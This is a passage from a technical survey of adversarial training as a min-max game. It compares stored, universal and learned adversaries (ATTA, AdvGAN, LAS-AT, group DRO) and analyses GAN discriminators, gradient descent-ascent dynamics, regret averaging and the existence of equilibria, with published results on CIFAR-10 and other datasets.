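An earlier example shows why starting an attack from a stored perturbation can be better than restarting it. With L = θ₁δ + θ₂δ², an attack that took one step from δ = 0 weakened as θ₁ shrank, and the worst-case loss stalled at about 1.48. If the attack instead takes its one step from the last δ, again starting at θ = (1, 2) with η = 0.1, δ goes to 1 and stays there. The worst-case loss falls to 1.00 after ten updates, compared with 1.89 for the restarted attack. With a stored δ, the training loss is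 no longer a fixed function of θ, but training is closer to training on the worst-case loss.

In this example, the stored δ can also become out of date. After the tenth update, θ₁ becomes negative and the best response becomes δ = −1. The stored δ does not reach −1 until the 21st update, and the worst-case loss stays around 1.00 in the meantime. ATTA discards its stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because the network changes so much early in training that perturbations from that period soon become useless. It also has to undo the random shifts and flips that training applies to images, so that each perturbation lines up with its image. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

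Zheng and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

With one attack step, storing the perturbations turns a weak defence into a good one. The comparison with ten-step PGD is less fair, because the PGD network evidently trained for many more epochs. Ten-step ATTA needs as many gradient computations per epoch as ten-step PGD, yet its training took only a third as long. The extra epochs therefore account for about a factor of three in the 15-fold speedup of one-step ATTA. Robust overfitting during the longer run could also have lowered the PGD network's accuracy.

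### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a network when added to almost any image. Earlier defences recomputed it from scratch after each learner update, which made training very slow. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps one δ throughout training. After each learner update, the algorithm moves every pixel of δ by ε in the direction that raises the average loss on the current batch, then clips δ. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and a version that updates θ and δ from the same backward pass adds almost no computation.

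Passing δ from batch to batch is reasonable here because the attack uses one perturbation for all images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way classified 93.50% of clean images correctly and 91.8% under a universal attack. An ordinary network scored 9.2% under that attack, and a PGD-trained network scored 86.1%. PGD training prepares a network for a harder test, in which each image can have its own perturbation, so universal training's higher score does not make it the stronger defence in general.

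The universal δ is a list of numbers that persists through training and improves by gradient steps, so it fits the definition of a learned adversary, with ψ = δ and g(x; ψ) = ψ for every image x.

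## Adversaries with trained parameters of their own

A universal perturbation is an unusually simple learned adversary. Most are neural networks with weights ψ that produce a different perturbation g(x; ψ) for each image x.

L(θ, ψ) is the average loss when the adversary plays g(x; ψ). At step t the learner lowers L(θ, ψₜ), which depends on the adversary's stored weights as well as on θ. Two runs that reach the same θ can therefore have different losses, for instance if one run updated its adversary more times.

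A program could remove this dependence by training the adversary to its optimum after every learner update. The learner's loss would then be the maximum of L(θ, ψ) over all ψ, which is a fixed function of θ. Danskin's theorem would apply to it, with ψ in place of δ, if the adversary's weights stay in a closed, bounded set and the loss is smooth. So the objective moves because the program only partly retrains the adversary between learner updates, not merely because the adversary has trained weights. But even a fully trained adversary would usually give the learner a fixed loss different from φ.

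### One set of weights for every image

Like any attack that stays within the perturbation set, a learned adversary can reach at most the worst-case loss:

max over ψ of the average of L(θ, x + g(x; ψ), y) ≤ the average of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)] = φ(θ)

On the left, one choice of ψ has to serve every image. On the right, each image gets its own δ. The difference between the two sides is the parametric gap. (Researchers who use one network to replace many separate optimizations in statistics call a similar shortfall the amortization gap.)

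For example, suppose there are two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2, and the loss is δ on the first and −δ on the second, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst perturbations are 1 and −1, so φ = 1. Now let the adversary be g(x; ψ) = ψx, clipped to [−1, 1]. Its two perturbations always have the same sign, so it can raise the loss on one input only by lowering it on the other. The average loss is highest at ψ = −1/2, where it equals 1/4.

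A more flexible network would close this gap, but training might still not find its best weights. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) defines a "resource-bounded best response" as the best strategy a player can compute. This definition allows for gradient descent that gets stuck or runs out of time.

### Attack generators

The main attraction of a learned attacker is speed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, present AdvGAN, a generator that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. Training lowers the sum of three losses:

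- The first is low when the target classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.
- The second is low when a discriminator cannot tell the perturbed image from a real one.
- The third penalizes any perturbation whose Euclidean norm exceeds a chosen bound.

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimizes each image separately took more than three hours.

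AdvGAN also beat PGD on the public digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, lowering its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with about 93.7% under PGD. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares a generator with the exact worst case. PGD only approximates that worst case, and on this network it missed perturbations that the generator found.

AdvGAN trained against a fixed classifier, whereas the learner in adversarial training keeps changing. Xiao and colleagues also trained generators against undefended networks and tested the perturbations on adversarially trained ones. For a wide CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was 99.3% on the undefended version and 20.75% on a version trained against iterated attacks. The two versions came from separate training runs, so a single update would cause a much smaller drop. But the result shows how closely a generator can fit one target, and why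 it would need constant retraining inside a training loop.

### Feeding the adversary the learner's gradient

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trains an attacker network alongside the learner and compares three attacker designs. The first sees only the image. The second also receives the gradient of the learner's loss with respect to the image. The third runs the attacker twice with the same weights, and the second run uses a new gradient computed at the perturbed image. For each batch, the training program takes one step on the attacker's parameters ψ to raise the loss and one on the learner's parameters θ to lower it. It cuts the learner's learning rate tenfold three times during training but never cuts the attacker's, so the attacker's learning rate rises relative to the learner's.

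Their CIFAR-10 results were:

| Adversary in training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported | 1,311 |
| Image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | not reported | 294 |
| Image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Two gradient steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

The classifier trained against the image-only attacker was no more robust than an ordinary network. Jiang and colleagues explain on a poster about the work that this attacker "lacks the interaction with classifier". The attacker interacts with the classifier only when the attacker's own weights, ψ, are updated. If the classifier's weights, θ, change and ψ does not, the attacker produces exactly the same perturbation for each image.

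The gradient-fed attacker responds immediately to changes in the learner, because its input includes the gradient at the current θ. With ψ frozen, the attacker would have no memory, and the learner would train against a fixed function of θ. FGSM is the special case in which g multiplies the sign of the gradient by ε. A gradient-fed attacker is partly a recomputed attack, because its weights store a way of using the gradient, but much of its information about the current learner comes from the new gradient at each step.

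Tests in which each learned attacker attacked its own learner give a rough idea of the gap that remained at the end of training. Accuracy was 49.68% with one gradient and 52.71% with two. Under the 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was lower by 2.0 and 0.6 points respectively, so the learned attackers missed at least that many errors.

The improvement over PGD training is doubtful, though. Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04% baseline from Mądry and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning it. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the same architecture with PGD and early stopping, and got 55.08% under the 20-step attack. On CIFAR-100 they got 31.69%, against 31.03% for the two-step learned attacker. The time saved is more convincing. An epoch with the two-step attacker took 39% less time than one with PGD.

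Jiang and colleagues also report 79.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD when they add their attacker to a method that pushes an image's internal features towards those of another image. That would beat the top CIFAR-10 figures on RobustBench by more than five points, so masked gradients seem a likelier explanation than real robustness. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues report that feature scattering, another defence that perturbs internal features, had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.45% under an attack aimed at its features.

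### The same adversary, recomputed or learned

Dong and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between the two kinds of adversary, because they train against one adversary in both forms. It chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, with each pixel given by

δ = ε · tanh(u), where u is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ

It maximizes the average loss plus 0.01 times the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation.

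The recomputed version fits μ and σ separately for each image, with seven gradient steps and five random samples per step. The learned version trains a generator to output μ and σ from the image and two loss gradients, one at the image and one at its FGSM-perturbed copy. In a third version, the generator also takes random noise as input and outputs the perturbation directly, so the perturbation's distribution no longer has to be derived from a normal distribution.

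The table gives the share of test images that survived all six attacks in their evaluation. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Adversary in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.26% | 24.49% | 73.38% |
| Distribution, recomputed | 50.56% | 27.13% | 75.55% |
| Distribution, learned | 50.04% | 26.87% | 75.00% |
| Generator with noise | 49.81% | 26.80% | 74.13% |

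Learning μ and σ instead of recomputing them lowered accuracy by about half a point or less. Training with recomputed values took nearly five times as long as PGD training, while training with the generators took a little over half as long as PGD training. Dong and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because of the generator's limited capacity.

A closer approximation to the best response did not always train a better learner. TRADES is a different training loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. With this loss, the learned version reached 50.78% and the recomputed one 49.05%, but the two were nearly equal when the penalty was six times as heavy. The gains over PGD also shrank when the PGD baseline was well tuned. With early stopping, PGD training had 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step attack, and the three distributional methods had between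 54.43% and 55.01%.

Dong and colleagues also measured the gap directly by retraining the generators against several finished networks. On an ordinary network, the recomputed distribution left 0.00% accuracy and the two generators left 9.24% and 9.83%. On a PGD-trained network, the difference almost disappeared, with figures of 49.97%, 50.46% and 50.36%. (The generators probably had not trained on the test images, in which case some of the shortfall is a failure to generalize.) The gap probably shrinks because a robust network's loss is smoother, so the gradients in the generator's input better indicate where the worst perturbation lies. The parametric gap may therefore matter less in adversarial training than in attacks on ordinary networks.

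Dong and colleagues reran the attacker from Jiang and colleagues and could not reproduce the published results with the published settings. With their own settings, training against it gave 48.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, below the 50.03% they got from PGD training.

### Learning how to attack

A network can also control a PGD attack instead of replacing it. In *LAS-AT*, a "strategy network" takes each image as input and outputs the maximum perturbation, the step size and the number of steps. PGD then uses those settings to compute each perturbation from scratch against the current learner, so the strategy network's weights affect the perturbation only through the settings.

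The settings are discrete choices, so the program can't differentiate the loss with respect to them. It samples settings at random and uses REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, which changes the probability of each choice in proportion to the payoff that followed. The payoff is

L₁ + 2L₂ + 4L₃

where L₁ is the learner's loss on the attacked images. To get the other two terms, the program makes a trial update of the learner on those images. L₂ is minus the updated learner's loss under a standard PGD attack, and L₃ is minus its loss on clean images. The strategy network thus earns a reward when its attacks make the learner better, so the game is not zero-sum. In this respect it is as much a teacher as an adversary.

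With the same wide architecture as before, Jia and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.69% to 53.58%. Their method also beat a random search over the same settings. On a smaller network, PGD training gave 53.15% accuracy under a 10-step attack. Training with a strategy network that maximized only L₁ raised this to 53.88%, and using the full payoff raised it to 54.29%, so 0.73 points of the 1.14-point improvement came without the teaching terms.

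Robustness was slightly better when the strategy network was updated once every 40 learner updates, and so mostly used old weights, than when it was updated every time. The less frequent updates also cut the training time from 1,378 minutes to 365, compared with 261 for ordinary PGD training. The paper's text describes the schedule the other way round, but the times make sense only if the strategy network is updated less often than the learner.

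The objective still changes during training. The strategy network chose perturbation limits from across the range 3 to 15 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) early on, but mostly large ones later. The attack on the same θ would therefore be weaker early in training than late. Many of the limits also exceed the 8 used in testing, so the learner's loss can be higher than φ for the test's perturbation set.

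*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) replaces PGD's update rule with a recurrent network, which carries information from one attack step to the next, and trains it jointly with the classifier. The paper reports that this significantly improves robustness with both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

### The discriminator in a GAN

For the discriminator in a GAN, we can write down the exact best response. Let p be the density of the real data and q the density of the generator's samples, which depends on the generator's parameters θ. The discriminator D assigns each sample x a probability D(x) of being real. The payoff is

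V(θ, D) = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

Suppose D can be any function. We can then choose its value separately at each x. The derivative of the bracket with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is a maximum because the bracket is concave in D. To find the resulting loss, let m = (p + q)/2 and substitute D* into V:

V(θ, D*) = −log 4 + ∫ p log(p/m) dx + ∫ q log(q/m) dx = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p, q)

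JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the two integrals. It is zero when p and q are the same and reaches log 2 when they do not overlap. A generator that always faced D* would therefore have a fixed loss function, which would be lowest when the generated data matched the real data.

*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) proves that D* is the only maximizer when q is positive almost everywhere, so tied maximizers cannot make the gradient ambiguous. Goodfellow and colleagues' original convergence proof uses convexity instead. For a fixed D, the payoff is linear in q, so its maximum over D is convex in q, and the gradient at the best discriminator is a subgradient of this maximum. But training changes θ rather than q, and the payoff is not convex in θ.

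A discriminator that falls behind can mislead the generator badly. Suppose the real data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the generator produces heads 50% of the time. The best discriminator gives heads a probability of 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 of being real, and tails 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. Now freeze this discriminator and keep training the generator:

| Generator's share of heads | Loss against the frozen discriminator | Loss against the best discriminator |
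|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.285 | −1.285 |
| 0.8 | −1.471 | −1.386 |
| 1.0 | −1.594 | −1.237 |

The frozen discriminator rates heads as more real than tails, so the generator moves past the correct share of heads and ends up producing only heads. The generator's training loss falls throughout, but its loss against the best discriminator ends up higher than at the start. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that this kind of collapse, which they call "the Helvetica scenario", can happen when the generator trains too much without an update to the discriminator.

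Real discriminators also have a parametric gap. D* is chosen separately at every x, but actual training restricts both players to networks with parameters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes after deriving the same result. The best such discriminator gives a loss of at most 2 · JS(p, q) − log 4. If the discriminator can output only a constant, its best output is 1/2, and the loss is −log 4 for every generator.

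Cevher makes a related point about the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest possible difference between a discriminator's average output on real data and its average output on generated data, provided the discriminator's output never changes faster than its input. If the discriminator must be a network with a particular architecture, the largest difference defines a "neural network distance" instead, and each architecture gives a different one. The architecture is then part of the GAN's objective, much as ε is part of an image classifier's.

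Even with an exact best response, the generator can have a fixed objective and get no useful gradient from it. If p and q don't overlap, D* is 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then log 2, and small changes to the generator don't affect it. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) notes that such a constant discriminator causes problems in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that fully training the discriminator at each step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would overfit.

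The game between two networks also need not have an equilibrium. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the equilibrium Goodfellow and colleagues found is in the space of densities, not network weights. Gradient training can at best guarantee a local equilibrium, where neither network gains from a small change to its weights, and this can be arbitrarily far from a true equilibrium.

Their remedy is to keep many generators and discriminators and let each side play a random mixture. At each round, the program computes the equilibrium of the small game among the stored networks, then trains a new network for each side against the other side's mixture. If the new networks beat the mixtures, it adds them; otherwise it stops. Old discriminators can stay in the mixture, so this adversary keeps more from earlier training than an ordinary learned one does. Keeping them makes it harder for the generator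 to return to a mistake that the newest discriminator no longer detects.

### Adversaries in control

In control problems, the adversary disturbs a moving system over many steps. Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017. They train one controller to operate a simulated robot and a second to push it, and the second's reward is the negative of the first's. They alternate between the two, holding one fixed while training the other for several rounds.

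ATLA, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, also alternates, but its adversary distorts what the controller observes. A distortion now can cause a fall many steps later. A gradient attack computed on one observation at a time misses such delayed effects, but an adversary trained on whole episodes can learn to exploit them, so it can be stronger than the usual recomputed attack.

Alternating training can go wrong even in very simple systems. Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar studied it in 2020 for linear systems with quadratic costs. A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Let the state x change to x + u + w at each step, where the controller plays u = −kx and the adversary plays w = ℓx. The cost of a step is x² + u² − 25w², so the adversary pays for large disturbances. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

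J(k, ℓ) = (1 + k² − 25ℓ²) / (1 − (1 − k + ℓ)²)

provided that 1 − k + ℓ lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the state never dies away.

With k = 0.1 and no adversary, the state shrinks by 10% per step and the loss is 5.3. If the adversary raises ℓ to 0.05, the loss is 9.7, and at 0.09 it is 40.6. As ℓ approaches 0.1, the loss grows without limit. This controller's worst-case loss is therefore infinite, so the adversary has no best response and the learner has no slope to follow. A single gradient step by the adversary from ℓ = 0, with a learning rate of 0.002, takes ℓ to 0.101 and makes the system unstable. With k = 0.5, the worst disturbance raises the loss only from 1.67 to 1.71.

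Zhang, Hu and Başar found that alternating training can learn a destabilizing controller if the initial controller, such as k = 0.1, is stable by itself but not against the adversary. A different scheme retrains the adversary against the current controller before each controller update, so the learned adversary is almost a best response. They prove that this scheme converges to the best worst-case cost and keeps the system stable throughout if the initial controller is also stable against the adversary.

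## When learner and adversary are updated at the same speed

Fully retraining a learned adversary before every learner update takes more compute than most training programs have. The simplest alternative is for the learner and the adversary to each take one gradient step per round, with the same learning rate η. The standard example is L = θδ, the same payoff used earlier to show the harm that stale perturbations can do.

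### Two players in a circle

The gradient of θδ is δ for the learner and θ for the adversary. If both move at once, the updates are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηδₜ and δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + ηθₜ

For very small η, the path is close to a smooth curve with dθ/dt = −δ and dδ/dt = θ. Along that curve

d(θ² + δ²)/dt = 2θ · (−δ) + 2δ · θ = 0

The pair therefore stays at a constant distance from the origin, which is the game's only equilibrium, and circles it forever.

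Steps of finite size make things worse. If we square the two updates and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave

θₜ₊₁² + δₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(θₜ² + δₜ²)

The distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. With η = 0.1, the distance is about 1.64 times its initial value after 100 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not stop it.

If the players alternate, so that the adversary responds to θₜ₊₁ instead of θₜ, then θ² + δ² − ηθδ stays constant. For η below 2 this describes an ellipse, so the pair stays bounded but does not converge to the origin. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that simultaneous steps diverge and alternating steps stay bounded. Most people who train GANs alternate, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for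 Minimax Optimization* (2021), although most of the theory is about simultaneous steps.

In the table, both methods start at θ = 0.5 and δ = 0, with η = 0.1. The adversary must keep δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|.

| Updates | θ, simultaneous | δ, simultaneous | Worst-case loss, simultaneous | Worst-case loss, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
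| 16 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 32 | −0.59 | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 47 | −0.02 | −0.63 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −0.70 | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

θ passes zero, its best possible value, about every 31 steps, but δ is then near its largest and pushes θ past it. With simultaneous steps, δ reaches its limit after about 140 updates. The limit stops the spiral from growing, but θ and δ settle into a loop in which the worst-case loss varies between 0 and about 1.08. A best-response adversary with the same learning rate would have kept θ within 0.1 of zero once it got there.

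The payoff function θδ never changes in this game, and each learner step lowers its value by ηδ² for the current δ. But as with stale perturbations, the updates do not descend any function of θ alone, because θ passes through the same values in both directions. In continuous time, the pair (θ, δ) returns exactly to its starting point, so no function of θ and δ together can keep decreasing around the cycle either.

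### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in a tiny GAN, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its samples at θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With the original GAN loss, the payoff is

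L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t))

Near θ = ψ = 0, f is approximately linear with slope 1/2, so the payoff is approximately ψθ/2 plus a constant. Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² is constant in continuous time and that simultaneous steps increase it at any learning rate. In their experiments, alternating steps produced stable cycles.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator's slope ψ rises, which pushes the generator left. When the generator reaches the data, ψ is at its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope before it can push the generator back.

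A perfect discriminator would not help much here either, because the real and generated data overlap only when θ = 0. The worst-case loss is −log 4 at that point and −log 2 everywhere else, so the generator has no gradient to follow. The partly trained discriminator does provide one, but following it makes training circle instead of converging.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's payoff. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the Dirac-GAN then converges from nearby starting points if the learning rate is small enough. On the payoff θδ, the same penalty makes the adversary's problem strongly concave, with a best response of θ/γ and a worst-case loss of θ²/(2γ). With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, 100 simultaneous steps bring the pair to less than 1% of its starting distance from the origin. θ therefore converges to the minimum of a fixed function, the penalized worst-case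 loss, but that loss does not fall at every step because θ overshoots zero.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real GANs. Earlier work had proved local convergence without a penalty when the real and generated data are both spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the Dirac-GAN is the better model because images lie on thin surfaces within that space. In their image experiments, GANs trained without a penalty soon collapsed to a few kinds of output, while a similar penalty kept training stable for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. However, WGAN-GP, a popular variant, has worked well in practice even though they show that it fails on the Dirac-GAN. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds that a newer GAN loss gives exactly the same updates on the Dirac-GAN, so it also circles unless the discriminator has a penalty.

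### Averages that approach the min-max solution

If the iterates circle a point, their average is close to that point. In the simultaneous run in the table, the average θ over the first 100 rounds is −0.04, with a worst-case loss of 0.04, compared with 0.70 for the last θ.

This works for every payoff that is convex in θ and concave in δ, provided both players have low regret. A player's regret is how much better it would have done per round, on average, with the best single choice in hindsight. Let r₁ be the learner's regret and r₂ the adversary's, and write θ̄ and δ̄ for their average choices. Then

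φ(θ̄) = max over δ of L(θ̄, δ)
≤ max over δ of the average of L(θₜ, δ)
≤ the average of L(θₜ, δₜ) + r₂
≤ min over θ of the average of L(θ, δₜ) + r₁ + r₂
≤ min over θ of L(θ, δ̄) + r₁ + r₂
≤ min over θ of φ(θ) + r₁ + r₂

The first inequality uses convexity in θ, the next two use the definition of regret, and the fourth uses concavity in δ. The last holds because L(θ, δ̄) is never more than φ(θ). If both regrets shrink to zero, the worst-case loss of the average learner approaches the lowest possible value.

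In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire gave a simple low-regret algorithm and used it to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) gives bounds that hold against any opponent. The player keeps a weight for each of its n options, multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well that option just did, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Course notes from Princeton University bound the regret after T rounds by a constant times √(ln n / T).

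The argument also applies to a best-response adversary, which never has positive regret because it makes the best choice in every round, so only the learner's regret matters. *Lecture 9*, from a course on machine-learning theory, works through this case. In convex-concave games, a memoryless adversary and a persistent one with low regret can therefore both lead the average learner to the minimum of the same φ.

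Gradient steps have low regret only if the step size suits the length of the run. Gidel and colleagues show that with a fixed η and unbounded θ and δ, even the average of the iterates from simultaneous steps on θδ eventually diverges. Setting η = 1/√T for a run of T steps prevents this, because the distance from the origin then grows by a factor of at most √e, or about 1.65, over the run. The average converges to zero at a rate of 1/√T.

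For a deep network, the first inequality fails because the loss is not convex in θ, so averaging the weights of several good networks can give a bad one. A program could instead store all the networks and pick one at random for each input. Its expected loss would equal the average loss of the networks, but storing them all takes far more memory.

### Group weights as a persistent adversary

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a persistent adversary to train towards a fixed worst-case loss. Their adversary does not alter inputs. The training data come in m known groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and the adversary chooses how much weight q_g to give each group. The payoff is

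L(θ, q) = the sum over groups of q_g · L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. The adversary does best by putting all its weight on the worst group, so the maximum over q is exactly the worst-group loss. There is no parametric gap, because q can be any mixture of the groups.

Each step of the algorithm, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
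2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q × the loss on the example), then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on θ for that example, scaled by the group's weight.

The weights carry over from step to step, so the learner's loss depends on them as well as on θ. Yet Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in θ, the worst-group loss of the average θ over T steps approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/√T. Training with a learned adversary can therefore have a convergence guarantee for a fixed objective, even though single steps may raise it.

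An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, which is closer to a best response. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and say that changing the group weights gradually is important for stability. In this case, at least, it helped for the weights to depend on earlier steps.

The experiments used group DRO to train neural networks, where the theorem does not apply. The datasets were photographs of birds on land or water (Waterbirds), celebrity faces labelled by hair colour (CelebA), and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (MultiNLI). The table shows test accuracy on the worst group after tuning.

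| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for every group | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Equal weighting has a fixed objective and no adversary, and it provides most of the improvement on the two image datasets. The adversary makes a large difference only on MultiNLI. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights would always do as well as the adversary, but Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example where no fixed weights lead to the lowest worst-group loss.

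Good results also required strong regularization, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early. Without it, the networks fitted every training group almost perfectly, so the adversary had hardly any errors to emphasize, and group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. With a heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. These results show that the method works well, but they are little evidence of whether the networks reached the minimum of the worst-group loss.

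### Making the last step converge

Since averaging suits deep networks badly, researchers have looked for updates whose latest θ converges. Gidel and colleagues study an old method called extrapolation, in which both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. On θδ this gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηδₜ − η²θₜ and δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + ηθₜ − η²δₜ

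The two new terms pull the players towards the origin. Each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 times its starting value after 100 steps, whereas plain simultaneous steps increase it to 1.64 times. Extrapolation computes two gradients per update, but a variant computes only one by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. Gidel and colleagues report that their methods improved two standard measures of image quality by 4–6% on CIFAR-10.

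Update order also matters for more elaborate methods. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds that, in most of the cases it studies, the alternating version of a method converges whenever the simultaneous one does, and usually faster. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) studies momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. In some of its experiments, the method converges with alternating updates but diverges with simultaneous ones at the same settings.

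*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) analyzes plain alternating steps. On a game like θδ, its 1/T rate can apply only to the average of the iterates, because the iterates themselves stay on an ellipse.

### Is there an equilibrium to reach?

The game θδ has an equilibrium that the players fail to reach. Other games may have none. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a two-class game in which the adversary's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus a penalty for perturbing inputs. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes.

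Because of the penalty, the adversary moves only inputs it can push across the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose it moves all the positive examples out of a strip just inside the positive side. Any examples still in the strip are negative, so the classifier's best response is to label the strip negative. But that shifts the boundary, and the adversary now incurs the penalty for an attack suited to the old one.

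Without the penalty on perturbations, an equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. The adversary pushes every point towards the boundary, including points it cannot get across, and the best boundary stays where it was. Balcan and colleagues' linear game, which also has no such penalty, has a pure equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because an attack stops being optimal once the classifier has trained on it. This conclusion is too strong when the adversary recomputes its attack at every step, because a learner that descends φ needs neither an equilibrium nor a fixed attack.

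In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) drop the penalty and let both players randomize. They prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, min-max and max-min are equal, so the game always has approximate equilibria. It has an exact one if some random mixture of classifiers attains the minimum. The two results do not conflict, because the games differ in both the payoff and the players' options. Pinot and colleagues left open whether their own game has an equilibrium when both players randomize.

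Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with one negative example at 0 and positive examples at −1 and 1. The negative class and the positive class each have half the probability, and the adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. The adversary can make either of them wrong every time. If the learner tosses a coin between them, the adversary has to guess which way to move the point at 0, and the error rate falls to 3/4. At equilibrium the adversary tosses a coin too. (The example depends on having only these two classifiers. One that always answers "negative" would be wrong just half the time.)

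Meunier and colleagues show that the learner gains nothing by randomizing if the loss is convex in θ and the learner's parameters form a convex set. Deep networks do not meet both conditions. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that computers store network weights with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible networks and a mixed equilibrium must exist. But there are far too many networks to compute that equilibrium directly.

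Experiments on randomized classifiers have given mixed results. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network otherwise. This gave 55% accuracy under a PGD attack designed for the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Meunier and colleagues tested their own mixtures with stronger attacks and gained only a little over one point, while training took at least four times as long. The 13-point gain is therefore probably an overestimate.

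### How hard equilibria are to find

Even where an equilibrium exists, finding it may take too long. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a general min-max problem has even an approximate equilibrium. For example, the payoff (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1, has none and works much like matching pennies.

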